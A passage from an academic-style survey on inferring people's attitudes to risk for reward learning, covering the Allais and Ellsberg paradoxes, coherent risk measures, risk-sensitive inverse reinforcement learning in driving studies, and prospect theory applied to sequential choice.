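|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | 50% | 71% |
| Prospect theory, parameter 0.61 | 1.25 | 80% | 95% |

The choice of weighting function affects the assistant's behaviour at least as much as the answer to the philosophical question. Calling the weighting a mistake doesn't settle which of the person's choices was wrong. Under the squared function, k is always above 1.1, so the assistant always overrules the choice of the sure million. Under prospect theory's function, k could also be 1.07, and the assistant would then overrule the choice of the 10% chance instead.

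Philosophers and economists have responded to the Allais choices by rejecting expected utility theory, by calling the choices irrational, or by redescribing the outcomes so that the choices fit the theory, according to a review of *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

#### Savage's reply: an error

Savage gave the common answers when Allais put the questions to him in Paris in 1952. After thinking about the tickets, he changed his answer about the small chances, now preferring the 11% chance of the smaller prize, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". An assistant that assumed the squared function would have corrected his other answer instead and given him the mixed gamble, which he still didn't want.

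In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people see violations of rules such as independence as mistakes. They asked 110 participants whether they wanted each of six rules of rational choice to choose for them. For independence, 83% said yes, and 75% of those then violated it. The researchers showed participants each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. Across all six rules, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In most of the rest, they left the conflict as it was.

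This seems to support Savage well for the six rules together, but less well for independence alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included deliberately unattractive rules that reversed the real ones. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data rule by rule in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They found that people who had accepted independence were no more likely to change their choices to match it than people who had accepted its opposite were to change theirs to match that. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment, the share was 31% for both. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when they are pointed out, so the result doesn't show that the violations were deliberate.

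Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, dropped the unattractive rules and let participants revise all their choices. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up following and endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept violating it and rejected it. Of the violations they could classify, about 70% were intentional. They probably raised this figure by picking gambles in which avoiding regret gives people a reason to break the rules. One of their four rules was branch independence, which the Allais answers break. Under this rule, replacing an outcome that two gambles share should not change which one you prefer.

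On balance, the evidence is against treating every Allais answer as an error. But Herweg and colleagues also found people who made only mistakes, so a single policy would be wrong for many people. An assistant that can talk to the person could show them the ticket table and ask again.

#### Regret as part of the outcome

Another reply keeps expected utility and changes the list of outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than simply getting nothing, because you will blame yourself. If this regret costs g, on the scale where $1 million is worth 1, the mixed gamble is worth 0.89 + 0.10k − 0.01g, and the answers fit whenever

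$$1.1 < k < 1.1 + 0.1g.$$

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) makes this idea precise by letting utility depend on what would have happened under the other option, and shows that the $3,000 and $4,000 choices then fit expected utility.

The feasible set is no longer empty, but it's very large. Any k above 1.1 fits if g is big enough, and the two answers give no independent evidence of g. The regret also has to be severe. For k to be 2, it must be more than nine times as bad as winning $1 million is good (g > 9). Some people may feel regret that strongly. Herweg and colleagues cite an experiment in which 42% of participants chose a gamble with a worse distribution of prizes, apparently to avoid regret. But they also cite evidence that such effects are much weaker when the gambles are described in words instead of shown side by side.

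The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general worry, that expected utility theory becomes trivial if its defenders can split outcomes whenever they need to. If regret explains the person's choices, an assistant that chooses without telling them about the sure million maximises their reward by taking the mixed gamble, because they will have nothing to regret. Someone who weights probabilities would still want the million.

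#### Exploitability

A third argument is that people who violate independence can be made to lose money for certain. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post, sets out this standard argument and notes that people who violate the axiom can still rank all their options. The Allais gambles show how the certain loss arises.

Someone with the squared function and k = 2 owns the mixed gamble. They prefer the sure million, so they pay a trader a small fee to swap. The trader then draws a ticket and reveals only whether it is among the first eleven. If it isn't, the person gets $1 million, which the original gamble would also have paid. If it is, the person can keep the million or swap back to a 10/11 chance of $5 million. They value that chance at (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, so they pay a second fee to swap back. In both cases, they end up with what the original gamble would have paid, minus the fees.

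The trader's scheme works only on someone who doesn't foresee it. A person who expects the second swap will refuse to pay for the first, because the two together would return them to the gamble they already have. They lose no money, but they also can't get the sure million they prefer. They would even give up 0.0099, about 1% of the worth of a million, to avoid hearing the trader's news. Refusing free information is a drawback of violating independence, and a reason to doubt that the weighting is wise. It's a weaker reason for an assistant to overrule the person, because an assistant that takes the million and ignores further offers loses no money and has no need to avoid the news.

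#### Buchak's defence

Buchak thinks the Allais answers can be fully rational. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) distinguishes utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk as separate components of a rational decision. Knowing how much someone values each outcome does not settle how they should trade a guaranteed minimum against a chance of something better. Choosing the mixed gamble lowers the worst outcome from $1 million to nothing, whereas in the other question the worst outcome is nothing either way. A person who cares a lot about the minimum therefore has a reason to treat the two questions differently.

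The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the distinction with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility gives both the same curved utility function. An assistant that used that function would never bring the second drinker another cup, even when it was free and certain. This is a strong reason to keep risk attitudes out of the reward function, whether or not they are rational.

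The defence is less secure when the rest of the person's life is also uncertain. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether they also get something they value as much as $1 million, and that this value adds to the value of whatever they win from the gambles. With the squared function, choosing the sure million now requires k to be below 1.27, and choosing the 10% chance of $5 million requires it to be above 1.60, so again no value of k fits both choices. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a problem of this kind, and Buchak responded in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). The range from 1.21 to 2.99 therefore depends on a further assumption in the decision model, that the person judges the gambles separately from everything else that might happen to them.

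## Drivers behind an erratic car: inferring a coherent risk measure

Allais's gambles come with stated probabilities. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which some of the probabilities are missing. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. A second contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. If a red ball wins $10, people overwhelmingly prefer to draw from the first urn. They still prefer it if a black ball wins instead.

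Let q be the share of red balls that someone expects in the unknown urn. Their preference when red wins means that q is below 0.5, and their preference when black wins means that 1 − q is below 0.5, but both can't be true. A different utility function can't help, because there are only two outcomes and everyone prefers $10 to nothing. The weighting functions that explained Allais's choices don't help either. If w rises with probability, then w(q) < w(0.5) and w(1 − q) < w(0.5) lead to the same contradiction. The contradiction comes from assuming that the person has a single probability in mind.

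Suppose instead that they consider every share of red balls from 40% to 60%, and judge each bet by the worst of these. They then treat the unknown urn as offering a 40% chance of winning, whichever colour wins, and the known urn as offering 50%. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the choices with the full range from 0% to 100%, but any range that extends to both sides of 50% would explain them. We can therefore infer little from the two choices about how wide the range is. Someone who considers the full range would even prefer an urn with one winning ball in a hundred to the unknown urn.

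This caution may be partly a mistake. Someone who is free to choose the winning colour can choose it at random, which gives an even chance of winning with either urn. *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion* reports an experiment in which people who had learned about the paradox were less averse to ambiguity, but still somewhat averse.

### From four axioms to a set of probabilities

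Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, developed an IRL method for demonstrators who act on a range of probabilities, and Singh and colleagues extended it. Both papers use costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. They assume that the demonstrator compares actions by a coherent risk measure, a concept that Philippe Artzner and three co-authors introduced to finance in 1999. A risk measure ρ is coherent if it satisfies four axioms for all uncertain costs Z and Z′:

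- Monotonicity: if Z is never higher than Z′, whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost a adds exactly a to the risk, so ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all costs by λ ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by λ, so ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z).
- Subadditivity: two costs together are at most as risky as the sum of their separate risks, so ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

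A risk measure is subadditive if the risk of two positions together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. Quantiles can violate this. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 4% chance of costing the lender 100. The 95% quantile of the cost is 0 for each loan but 100 for the pair, because the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%. CVaR, the average cost over a given share of the worst outcomes, is coherent and therefore subadditive. For the worst 5%, it is 80 for each loan and 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

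Positive homogeneity rules out exponential utility, under which people become more cautious as the stakes grow. Singh and colleagues see this as an advantage, citing Matthew Rabin's proof that under expected utility, even slight caution when the stakes are moderate implies absurd caution when they are large.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that robots should assess risk according to a set of axioms because this makes their assessments rational. Using the axioms in IRL instead assumes that people already follow them, which has to be tested on people.

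The method rests on a theorem that Artzner and his co-authors proved. If there are finitely many possible events, a risk measure is coherent exactly when there is a closed, convex set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions such that

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z].$$

The agent works out the average cost under every distribution in a set, called the risk envelope, and bases its decisions on the highest average. Such an agent satisfies subadditivity because when it assesses two costs separately, each can have its own worst distribution, but when it assesses their sum, both must share one.

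An agent minimises expected cost if the envelope contains only the true distribution, and prepares for the worst event if it contains every distribution. CVaR's envelope lies between these extremes. For the driver who judged the mountain pass by its worst 20% of outcomes, the envelope includes distributions that put the chance of getting stuck anywhere from 0% to 50%, although the true chance is 10%.

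The same envelope fits a driver who has no special dislike of risk but doesn't know how often the pass ices over, and so prepares for the highest chance of ice they consider possible. Singh and colleagues see covering both cases with one model as a strength. It also makes an assistant's job harder, because telling both drivers the true chance should change only the uncertain driver's behaviour.

### How an action narrows the envelope

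Suppose that a driver is following a car that may brake, and chooses a gap of $u$ car lengths. If the leader brakes, the cost is $(10-u)^2$, and otherwise it is $u^2$. When the chance of braking is $v$, the average cost is

$$u^2 + v\,(100 - 20u),$$

which is lowest at $u = 10v$. A driver who minimises expected cost and thinks that the leader brakes 30% of the time will therefore keep a gap of 3.

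An observer who knows these costs but not the driver's envelope starts with every $v$ from 0 to 1, and sees a gap of 4. This gap minimises the average cost only if the chance of braking is 40%, and the average cost is then 24. At this gap, any higher chance of braking gives a higher average. If the envelope contained such a chance, the driver would have kept a larger gap, so the observer can rule out everything above 40%.

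To find the lower end, the observer needs a situation in which the driver benefits if the leader brakes. Suppose the leader brakes only to turn off the road. If it drives on, the driver is stuck behind it and incurs an extra cost of 100, whatever the gap. The worst case is now the lowest chance of braking, and the observer can infer from a gap of 2 that this is 20%. The envelope therefore runs from 20% to 40%, and, as with Ellsberg's urns, no single probability explains both actions.

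The general method works the same way. No small change to the demonstrator's best action lowers the worst-case average cost, so the action would satisfy the optimality conditions if the demonstrator's only belief were some blend of the worst distributions in the envelope. The observer doesn't know this blend, but can find the highest average cost, τ′, among all distributions that satisfy these conditions. The true worst-case average cost cannot exceed τ′, so the observer discards every distribution under which the action's average cost is higher. Average cost is linear in the probabilities, so each action leaves a half-space. The estimate is the intersection of these half-spaces with the set of all distributions. Finding each half-space requires only a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

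Singh and colleagues proved that the estimate eventually predicts every action correctly if the costs are known and strictly convex in the action, the demonstrator makes no errors, the demonstrations cover all situations densely, and a mild technical condition holds. In their simulations with three possible events, about 20 demonstrations were enough to recover the envelope closely.

Predicting actions doesn't always require the exact envelope. In the original car-following problem, a gap of 5 has a cost of 25 whether or not the leader brakes, so a driver keeps this gap for any envelope that includes 50%. But seeing this gap doesn't let the observer rule out any probability of braking. In a new situation, the observer would use a range from 0% to 100%, treating their own uncertainty as the driver's pessimism, and might predict extreme caution from a driver whose range is narrow.

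The cuts are also permanent. If the driver with the range from 20% to 40% once carelessly keeps a gap of 2 in the original problem, the observer rules out everything above 20% for good. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't undo a cut when a demonstrator's attitude changes.

### When the costs are unknown too

Usually the observer doesn't know the costs either. Both papers write the cost as a weighted sum of features, such as being too close or too far away. The weights $c_h$ are non-negative and can be scaled to add up to 1 without loss of generality, because positive homogeneity makes the scale of the costs irrelevant. The average cost now contains products $v_j c_h$ of the probability of event $j$ and the weight of feature $h$, so the optimality conditions are no longer linear.

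The solution is to treat each product as a single unknown, $z_{jh}$, and to make the cuts in the space of these products. Suppose the leader brakes with a probability of 0.4, and the driver gives closeness a weight of 0.7 and distance a weight of 0.3. With a row for each event and a column for each feature, the products are

$$z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & 0.12 \\ 0.42 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows add up to the probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, and the columns to the weights, 0.7 and 0.3. But the following matrix has the same sums:

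$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.40 & 0 \\ 0.30 & 0.30 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No single pair of weights can describe someone who cares only about closeness when the leader brakes, and equally about closeness and distance when it doesn't. A matrix of true products has rank one, meaning its rows are multiples of each other. A linear program can't enforce this condition, so Singh and colleagues check afterwards whether the corners of the estimated region are close to rank one and whether they all give similar weights. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered tightly around the true ones.

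For their driving experiment, Majumdar and colleagues separated costs from risk in a different way. They divided driving into a phase in which the driver prepares for the leader's next manoeuvre and a phase in which the driver reacts to it. While reacting, the driver faces no uncertainty until the next manoeuvre, so attitudes to risk shouldn't matter, and ordinary IRL can recover the cost weights. The driver's behaviour during the preparation phase then reveals the envelope. This design is attractive because it identifies the costs without any assumption about risk.

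### Looking two manoeuvres ahead

The design becomes intractable when drivers plan for several manoeuvres by the lead car. The observer sees only how the driver reacts to what the lead car did, and would have to reconstruct the driver's plans for everything else it might have done. Singh and colleagues therefore replaced the cuts with a likelihood. The envelope has a fixed shape with adjustable sides, which in their driving study are upper and lower limits on the probability of each manoeuvre. In their model, the driver chooses among a fixed set of control sequences, each with probability proportional to exp(−β × risk), the Boltzmann formula with risk in place of expected cost. The method then searches for the limits and cost weights that make the observed driving most probable. It tolerates driving errors, but it is no longer guaranteed to converge.

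The risk of a sequence covers two manoeuvres, and Singh and colleagues evaluate it in a nested way:

$$\rho\big(C_1 + \rho(C_2)\big).$$

For each possible first manoeuvre, the driver works out the worst-case average cost of what follows. The driver then adds these to the first-stage costs and takes the worst-case average again.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows that, without nesting, an agent can make a plan that it later abandons. In the paper's example, an agent maximises the average of the worst 10% of its outcomes. It has a 90% chance of a reward of 2, and otherwise reaches a decision where it can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2. At the start, planning to gamble looks better, because the worst 10% of all outcomes then averages 0.7 instead of 0. But if the agent reaches the decision, the worst 10% of the gamble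 is −2, so it takes the 0 instead. An agent that uses nested evaluation solves the last decision first, so it never makes a plan that it will break.

Nesting can also lead to extreme caution. In a variation on this example, a nested agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5, because the larger loss requires four successive events, each with a 10% chance, and the agent treats each one as certain. The effect is large even over two stages. If a driver's envelope lets the probability of a deceleration be as high as 85%, nesting lets the driver act as if two in a row had a probability of 72%. An observer who assumes nesting could therefore infer the wrong envelope for someone who assesses the whole trip at once.

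### Ten drivers in a simulator

Singh and colleagues tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants had to follow a leading car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car did nothing, accelerated, decelerated or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The researchers told participants what the manoeuvres were and that their own driving didn't affect them, but not how likely each one was. After about a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to provide training data and another for test data.

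The cost function had six features: being too close or too far behind (two separate features), differences in speed, changes in acceleration, sideways distance from the leader, and leaving the road. For comparison, the researchers fitted a standard maximum-entropy IRL model with the same features and the same kind of random error. This model is risk-neutral, meaning that it averages costs using the true probabilities of the manoeuvres.

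The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leader better for all ten drivers, with errors 2.6% to 22.0% smaller. It predicted forward speed better for nine of them, by up to 23.1%. The improvement averaged about 11% for both measures and was largest for participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. Participant 4 followed at about three car lengths, and the two models predicted this driver's distance and speed about equally well. The envelope recovered for participant 4 showed no particular bias, as one would expect of someone close to risk-neutral.

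In Participant 2's envelope, the probability of a deceleration ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85. When this driver came within four car lengths of the leader, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking, with a probability of 0.89 in one case, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the driver would get closer. The risk-sensitive model did worse at a few moments when the cars were five or six lengths apart. Singh and colleagues attribute this to slight overfitting of the envelope and recommend more training data.

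The true probability of a deceleration, 0.3, is below this range, so even the most optimistic distribution in the envelope overestimates decelerations. If participant 2 had known the probabilities and merely disliked risk, as someone who uses CVaR does, the envelope would have included the true distribution along with more pessimistic ones. Much of the driver's caution may therefore have come from overestimating this probability, which is unsurprising after a minute of practice. The study did not include a model that minimises expected cost under a single distribution fitted to each driver, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the worst-case rule and how much from no longer assuming that drivers know probabilities they were not told.

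### What the drivers seemed to care about

Singh and colleagues report four of the six cost weights for two drivers:

| Feature | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 5, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too close | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Too far behind | 0.517 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.231 |
| Difference in speed | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.186 | 0.317 |
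| Changes in acceleration | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

For participant 5, the choice of decision model changes the apparent priorities. The weight on being too far behind is 1.2 times the weight on being too close under the risk-neutral model, and 8.5 times under the risk-sensitive model. Because the two features have different scales, only the change between the ratios is meaningful. A self-driving car that minimised expected cost using the risk-sensitive weights would accept being close to the leader much more readily than one using the risk-neutral weights. The combined weight on sideways distance and leaving the road also falls, from 20% of the total under the risk-neutral model to 5% under the risk-sensitive model.

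The weights for participant 2 barely move, even though the predictions for this driver improved the most. The largest change is less than 0.05, although it doubles the small weight on being too close. Almost all of the improvement came from the envelope. Singh and colleagues conclude that adjusting the costs cannot replace a model of risk, and participant 2 is good evidence for this, at least with these six features. A better fit doesn't guarantee that the costs change much, and an observer can't tell in advance whether a driver will resemble participant 2 or participant 5.

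It is unclear which weights are right for participant 5. The risk-sensitive model predicted this driver's distance from the leader 13.3% better, but the test used the same game and manoeuvres as the training. It therefore didn't show whether the weights carry over to a new situation, which is the main reason for recovering costs. The envelope is also hard to interpret, because it gives decelerations a very low probability and leaves a wide range for accelerations. Singh and colleagues link this uncertainty to the driver's habit of braking early, but fear that the leader will pull away seems to be a reason to speed up.

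*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a version of the game in which the costs are known and only the attitude to risk is in question. It adds a rare emergency brake and trains artificial drivers to optimise CVaR. The best method learned to keep a safer distance and use the pedals less. A large gap can therefore come from the decision rule alone, and an observer who sees only the gap could mistake it for a strong dislike of being close.

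### Where the model can mislead

In the earlier experiment by Majumdar and colleagues, ten people used a joystick to follow a simpler simulated car. The risk-sensitive method predicted distances better than the risk-neutral model for eight of them, in some cases by 30%. But for participant 9, its average error was 11.6, compared with 5.6 for the risk-neutral model. The recovered envelope covered almost every possible distribution, so the method predicted that this driver would prepare for nearly anything. The researchers suggest that the method needed more data.

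Errors elsewhere in the model can also distort the inferred envelope. The most cautious driver in that experiment dropped back even further than the risk-sensitive method predicted. Majumdar and colleagues point out that they had assumed drivers knew exactly how much the leader could slow down, but participants had rarely seen it slow down and may have overestimated how much it could. A driver who expects harder braking can look the same as one who expects more frequent braking. The researchers also picked the cost features by hand, and a missing feature could distort the envelope similarly.

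Both experiments assume that nothing the driver does affects the leader, so the same envelope can describe the probabilities of the leader's few manoeuvres whichever action the driver takes. The assumption doesn't hold for the commuter in the background section, whose bicycle breaks down only after being ridden, because each action would need its own set of probabilities. Nor does it hold in real traffic, where drivers respond to each other. Singh and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.

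A coherent risk measure also cannot represent a preference for risk. As long as the envelope contains the true distribution, the worst-case average cost is at least as high as the true average cost, so the demonstrator never pays more for a gamble than it is worth on average. To fit the model to someone who buys lottery tickets, we have to assume that they overestimate their chances of winning.

Chen and colleagues encountered a driver like this when they let the observer control the leading car. Many demonstrations are redundant because they cut the envelope where earlier ones already have. Their method predicts the direction of the cuts each manoeuvre is likely to produce, and favours manoeuvres likely to cut in new directions. In simulations with six randomly generated demonstrators, the estimates improved faster and varied less between runs.

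The evidence from people is weaker. Chen and colleagues analysed a session in which the leader's manoeuvres followed fixed probabilities. They didn't compare drivers with and without the new method, because people change their driving style between sessions. One participant kept a high speed for about four seconds while closing in on the leader, and this produced the main boundary of the envelope. The leader accelerated at that moment, and the method would have given that manoeuvre a probability of 42%, the highest of the three options but not by much. Chen and colleagues call the driver risk-seeking, but their model represents the behaviour as a belief that the leader was unlikely to brake.

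### Larger tests, and a problem with mice

Gagne and Dayan tested CVaR on far more people, though not in a driving task. They reanalysed the choices of 792 participants who had each made 200 pairs of decisions for small rewards, whose probabilities drifted over time. After a penalty for its two extra parameters, a model with CVaR fitted 40.2% of the participants better than one based on averages did. Many of these people seemed to consider only the worst fifth of outcomes or less.

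For these participants, leaving out risk distorted other parts of the model. Someone who dislikes uncertainty tends to stay with a familiar option after several bad results, because they know even less about the alternative. A model based on averages can explain this only as slow learning or a habit of repeating choices. Gagne and Dayan confirmed this by simulating people who had no such habit. Fitting the model based on averages to their choices still indicated one. The participants' data could not distinguish nested evaluation from the alternatives because the task was too short for them to differ.

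It is harder to determine whether an envelope reflects beliefs or an attitude to risk. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, fitted a nested CVaR model to 26 mice exploring an unfamiliar object. Some mice soon approached it confidently, while others stayed cautious throughout. The model gave each mouse its own risk aversion and its own initial beliefs about the danger of a predator. For every mouse, greater risk aversion could make up for a weaker initial belief in danger, and vice versa. A risk-neutral model with only the beliefs varying fitted the behaviour equally well, but a model with only risk aversion varying did not.

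An experimenter can tell human drivers that the leader decelerates 30% of the time, which is impossible with mice. If participant 2 then moved closer, the large gap was at least partly due to a mistaken belief. If not, it would be more reasonable to treat the caution as an attitude to risk.

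## Grid worlds, ride-sharing passengers and two-player navigation: prospect theory in sequential choice

A coherent risk measure treats gains and losses alike, so someone who is cautious about gains must be equally cautious about losses. Many people, however, take a sure $50 over an even chance of winning $100, but would rather face an even chance of losing $100 than a sure loss of $50. Cumulative prospect theory reproduces both choices because it measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

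Tversky and Kahneman fitted prospect theory to single gambles. A demonstrator in a Markov decision process collects a reward at every step, and each action changes what can happen later. To apply the theory there, an observer has to decide where the reference point lies and what the value function applies to.

### Where does a loss begin?

The commuter with the old bicycle shows how much depends on this. Riding has a reward of 11, taking the bus 9 and a day of repairs 0. A ride leads to a breakdown 20% of the time, and tomorrow's reward counts half as much as today's. In this example, losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, and there is no curvature or probability weighting.

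The value function could apply to each day's reward. With a reference point of 0, none of the rewards is a loss, and the commuter rides as before. But a commuter who thinks of the bus as normal has a reference point of 9. A ride is then a gain of 2, and a repair day is a loss of 9, which loss aversion scales up to 20.25. Riding adds 2 today and subtracts an average of 0.5 × 0.2 × 20.25 = 2.025 tomorrow, so the bus is now slightly better, even though the rewards and the loss aversion haven't changed.

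The function could also apply to the return. Over five days with four rides and one repair, the commuter ends up 1 behind someone who took the bus every day (ignoring discounting), and the function values that loss at −2.25. Applied to each day separately, it values the same week at 8 − 20.25 = −12.25. Applying it to the total lets gains cancel losses, but today's choice can then depend on how far ahead or behind the commuter already is.

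A third possibility is that people react to surprises. Ratliff and Mazumdar assume this in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, first released in 2017 and published in a journal in 2020.

### Balancing good and bad surprises

Their model applies the value function to the temporal difference, a quantity from ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

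This is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value that the demonstrator had assigned to the action. It is positive when things turn out better than expected. The action values $Q^*$ are those that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[v(y)] = 0$$

for every state and action. (The general version has an adjustable number in place of the 0, but Ratliff and Mazumdar set both this number and the reference point to zero in their experiments.) If $v(y) = y$, the equation is just the usual definition of $Q^*$. If bad surprises weigh more, an action's value has to fall until the good and bad surprises balance again.

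For the commuter, the value of riding falls from 20 to 18.64. A ride that the bicycle survives then counts as a gain of 1.68 and a breakdown as a loss of 2.98, and 0.8 × 1.68 is about equal to 0.2 × 2.25 × 2.98. The bus involves no uncertainty and is worth 9 + 0.5 × 18.64 = 18.32. Riding is still better, but by 0.32 instead of 1, so a commuter with Boltzmann noise and β = 1 rides on 58% of working mornings instead of 73%. The bus would be better if losses weighed more than 3.2 times as much as gains.

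Multiplying $v$ by a constant doesn't change the equation's solution, so an observer can infer the ratio between the weights on losses and gains from behaviour, but not the two weights separately. When an action has only two possible outcomes, loss aversion is indistinguishable from a distorted probability. Here the commuter behaves exactly like someone who averages outcomes and believes that 36% of rides end in a breakdown.

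Outcomes that the commuter already expects are never losses. A repair day has a reward of 0, but by then the commuter knows that the bicycle is broken. The model therefore lacks one of prospect theory's best-known predictions. As with a coherent risk measure, adding the same amount to every outcome of a gamble doesn't change how the model treats the risk. If bad surprises weigh more than good ones and both have the same curvature, the model's demonstrator prefers a sure loss of $50 to an even chance of losing $100, whereas people usually gamble.

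### Fitting the value function to behaviour

The standard value function has a practical problem at the reference point. With an exponent below 1, its slope becomes infinite there, and an algorithm that adjusts values in proportion to $v(y)$ becomes unstable or has to take tiny steps. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore shift the curve slightly:

$$v(y) = \begin{cases} k_+(y+\epsilon)^{\zeta_+} - k_+\epsilon^{\zeta_+} & \text{if } y > 0,\\ -k_-(-y+\epsilon)^{\zeta_-} + k_-\epsilon^{\zeta_-} & \text{if } y \le 0.\end{cases}$$

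The weights $k_+$ and $k_-$ control loss aversion, the exponents $\zeta_+$ and $\zeta_-$ control curvature, and ε is a small positive constant. With an exponent of 0.88, a weight of 1 and ε = 0.01, the slope at the reference point is 1.53. The curve keeps its shape and approaches the original as ε shrinks.

The inference then works as follows:

1. Guess the four parameters.
2. Start from any action values and repeatedly add a small multiple of $\mathbb{E}[v(y)]$ to each. For bounded rewards and a small enough multiple, this update brings any two sets of values within a suitable range closer together, so it converges to a single solution.
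3. Turn the action values into choice probabilities with the Boltzmann formula, and calculate how probable the observed choices are.
4. Work out how this probability would change with each parameter, which takes a second fixed-point equation because the parameters also affect all future values.
5. Move the parameters in the direction that makes the observed choices more probable, and repeat.

The last step can get stuck at a local optimum. In the experiments, the researchers started from five random guesses and kept the best result.

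This procedure takes the reward function as given and infers the attitude to risk, which is the reverse of the usual IRL problem. In the experiments, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the Boltzmann parameter are also known. The method does not capture probability weighting in general, although it can imitate it when there are two outcomes.

### The grid world and the ride-sharing passengers

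The first test was a grid world, a standard problem in which an agent moves from square to square. The agent moved in the intended direction 93% of the time and in each of the seven other directions 1% of the time. One final square had a reward of +1 and another had a reward of −1. Most other squares had a reward of +0.1, but some had −0.1. The researchers simulated five agents, ranging from one that took risks for gains to one that weighed losses five times as heavily as gains, and recorded 1,000 runs by each.

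They compared the true and fitted behaviour by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. With the original value function, the average distance over all squares was between 0.015 and 0.047. The smoothed function reduced it to between 0.010 and 0.013, and the improvement was largest for the most loss-averse agent. In every case, the fitted model predicted the agent's most likely path.

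Fitting the wrong model worked almost as well by this last standard. The researchers took 10,000 runs by an agent with a prospect-theory value function and fitted an exponential function, which can't bend one way for gains and the other way for losses. The average distance rose from 0.015 to 0.054, but the most likely path was still correct. An observer who saw only the usual route could not have told which model was right. The 2020 journal version leaves out the exponential function, so its only test of a wrong model fits the smoothed curve to runs by an agent with the original one. This test is weak because the two curves are nearly the same.

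In a further simulation, the error shrank slightly faster than the inverse square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs roughly halved it. A computer can produce 1,000 runs quickly, but a person who makes one such trip per working day would need about four years.

The ride-sharing example appears only in the longer 2017 version. A passenger in Washington, D.C., wants a ride at 5 a.m. and can take one now or wait for a better price. The price multiplier is 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2 and can change every three minutes. A multiplier of 1.0 remains unchanged 88% of the time, and one of 2.2 remains unchanged 55% of the time. Waiting carries a small penalty, satisfaction with the ride declines over time, and a passenger who waits until the end must take the ride at the current price.

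The prices and travel times came from real data, but the passengers were simulated. The average distance between true and fitted behaviour was between 0.006 and 0.013 for the original value function. More loss-averse passengers were more likely to take the ride at once. The effect of curvature is less clear because the paper's text and a figure caption describe it in opposite directions. The researchers explain the effect by the sign of the expected reward, which is positive at the two lower multipliers and negative at the two higher ones. But in their model, a high price is a loss only if the passenger expected something better.

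### Two players who try not to collide

Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, addressed the harder problem of inferring the rewards and the decision model together. In their experiment, two simulated people cross a small room with obstacles and leave by different doors. They move at the same time, and their moves always succeed, so each is uncertain only about what the other will do.

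How the players predict each other depends on their depth of reasoning. A level-0 player yields to whatever the other is about to do. A level-1 player assumes the other is at level 0, and so expects them to yield. A level-2 player assumes the other is at level 1, and so expects them to push ahead. Players at every level make Boltzmann errors. The researchers stopped at level 2 because psychological studies suggest that most people reason no further.

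At each step, the player applies cumulative prospect theory to the current reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The weighting function can make the same player more careful or more reckless. The simulations set its parameter to 0.5, so a 90% chance that the other player yields counts as 59%, and a 10% chance counts as 20%. Two level-1 players therefore became more cautious and collided less often than risk-neutral ones. Level-2 players, who expected little help from each other, became bolder and collided more often.

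The reference point is 0 and every reward is at least 1, so no outcome is a loss and loss aversion plays no part. This restriction deals with the same problem that Ratliff and Mazumdar had, because it keeps rewards away from the steep part of the curve near the reference point. But the restriction has a drawback. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change an expected-value maximiser's choices in a process that never ends, whereas here it moves every outcome to a flatter part of the curve. The curve is also applied again at every step, which reduces the weight of future rewards even when nothing is uncertain.

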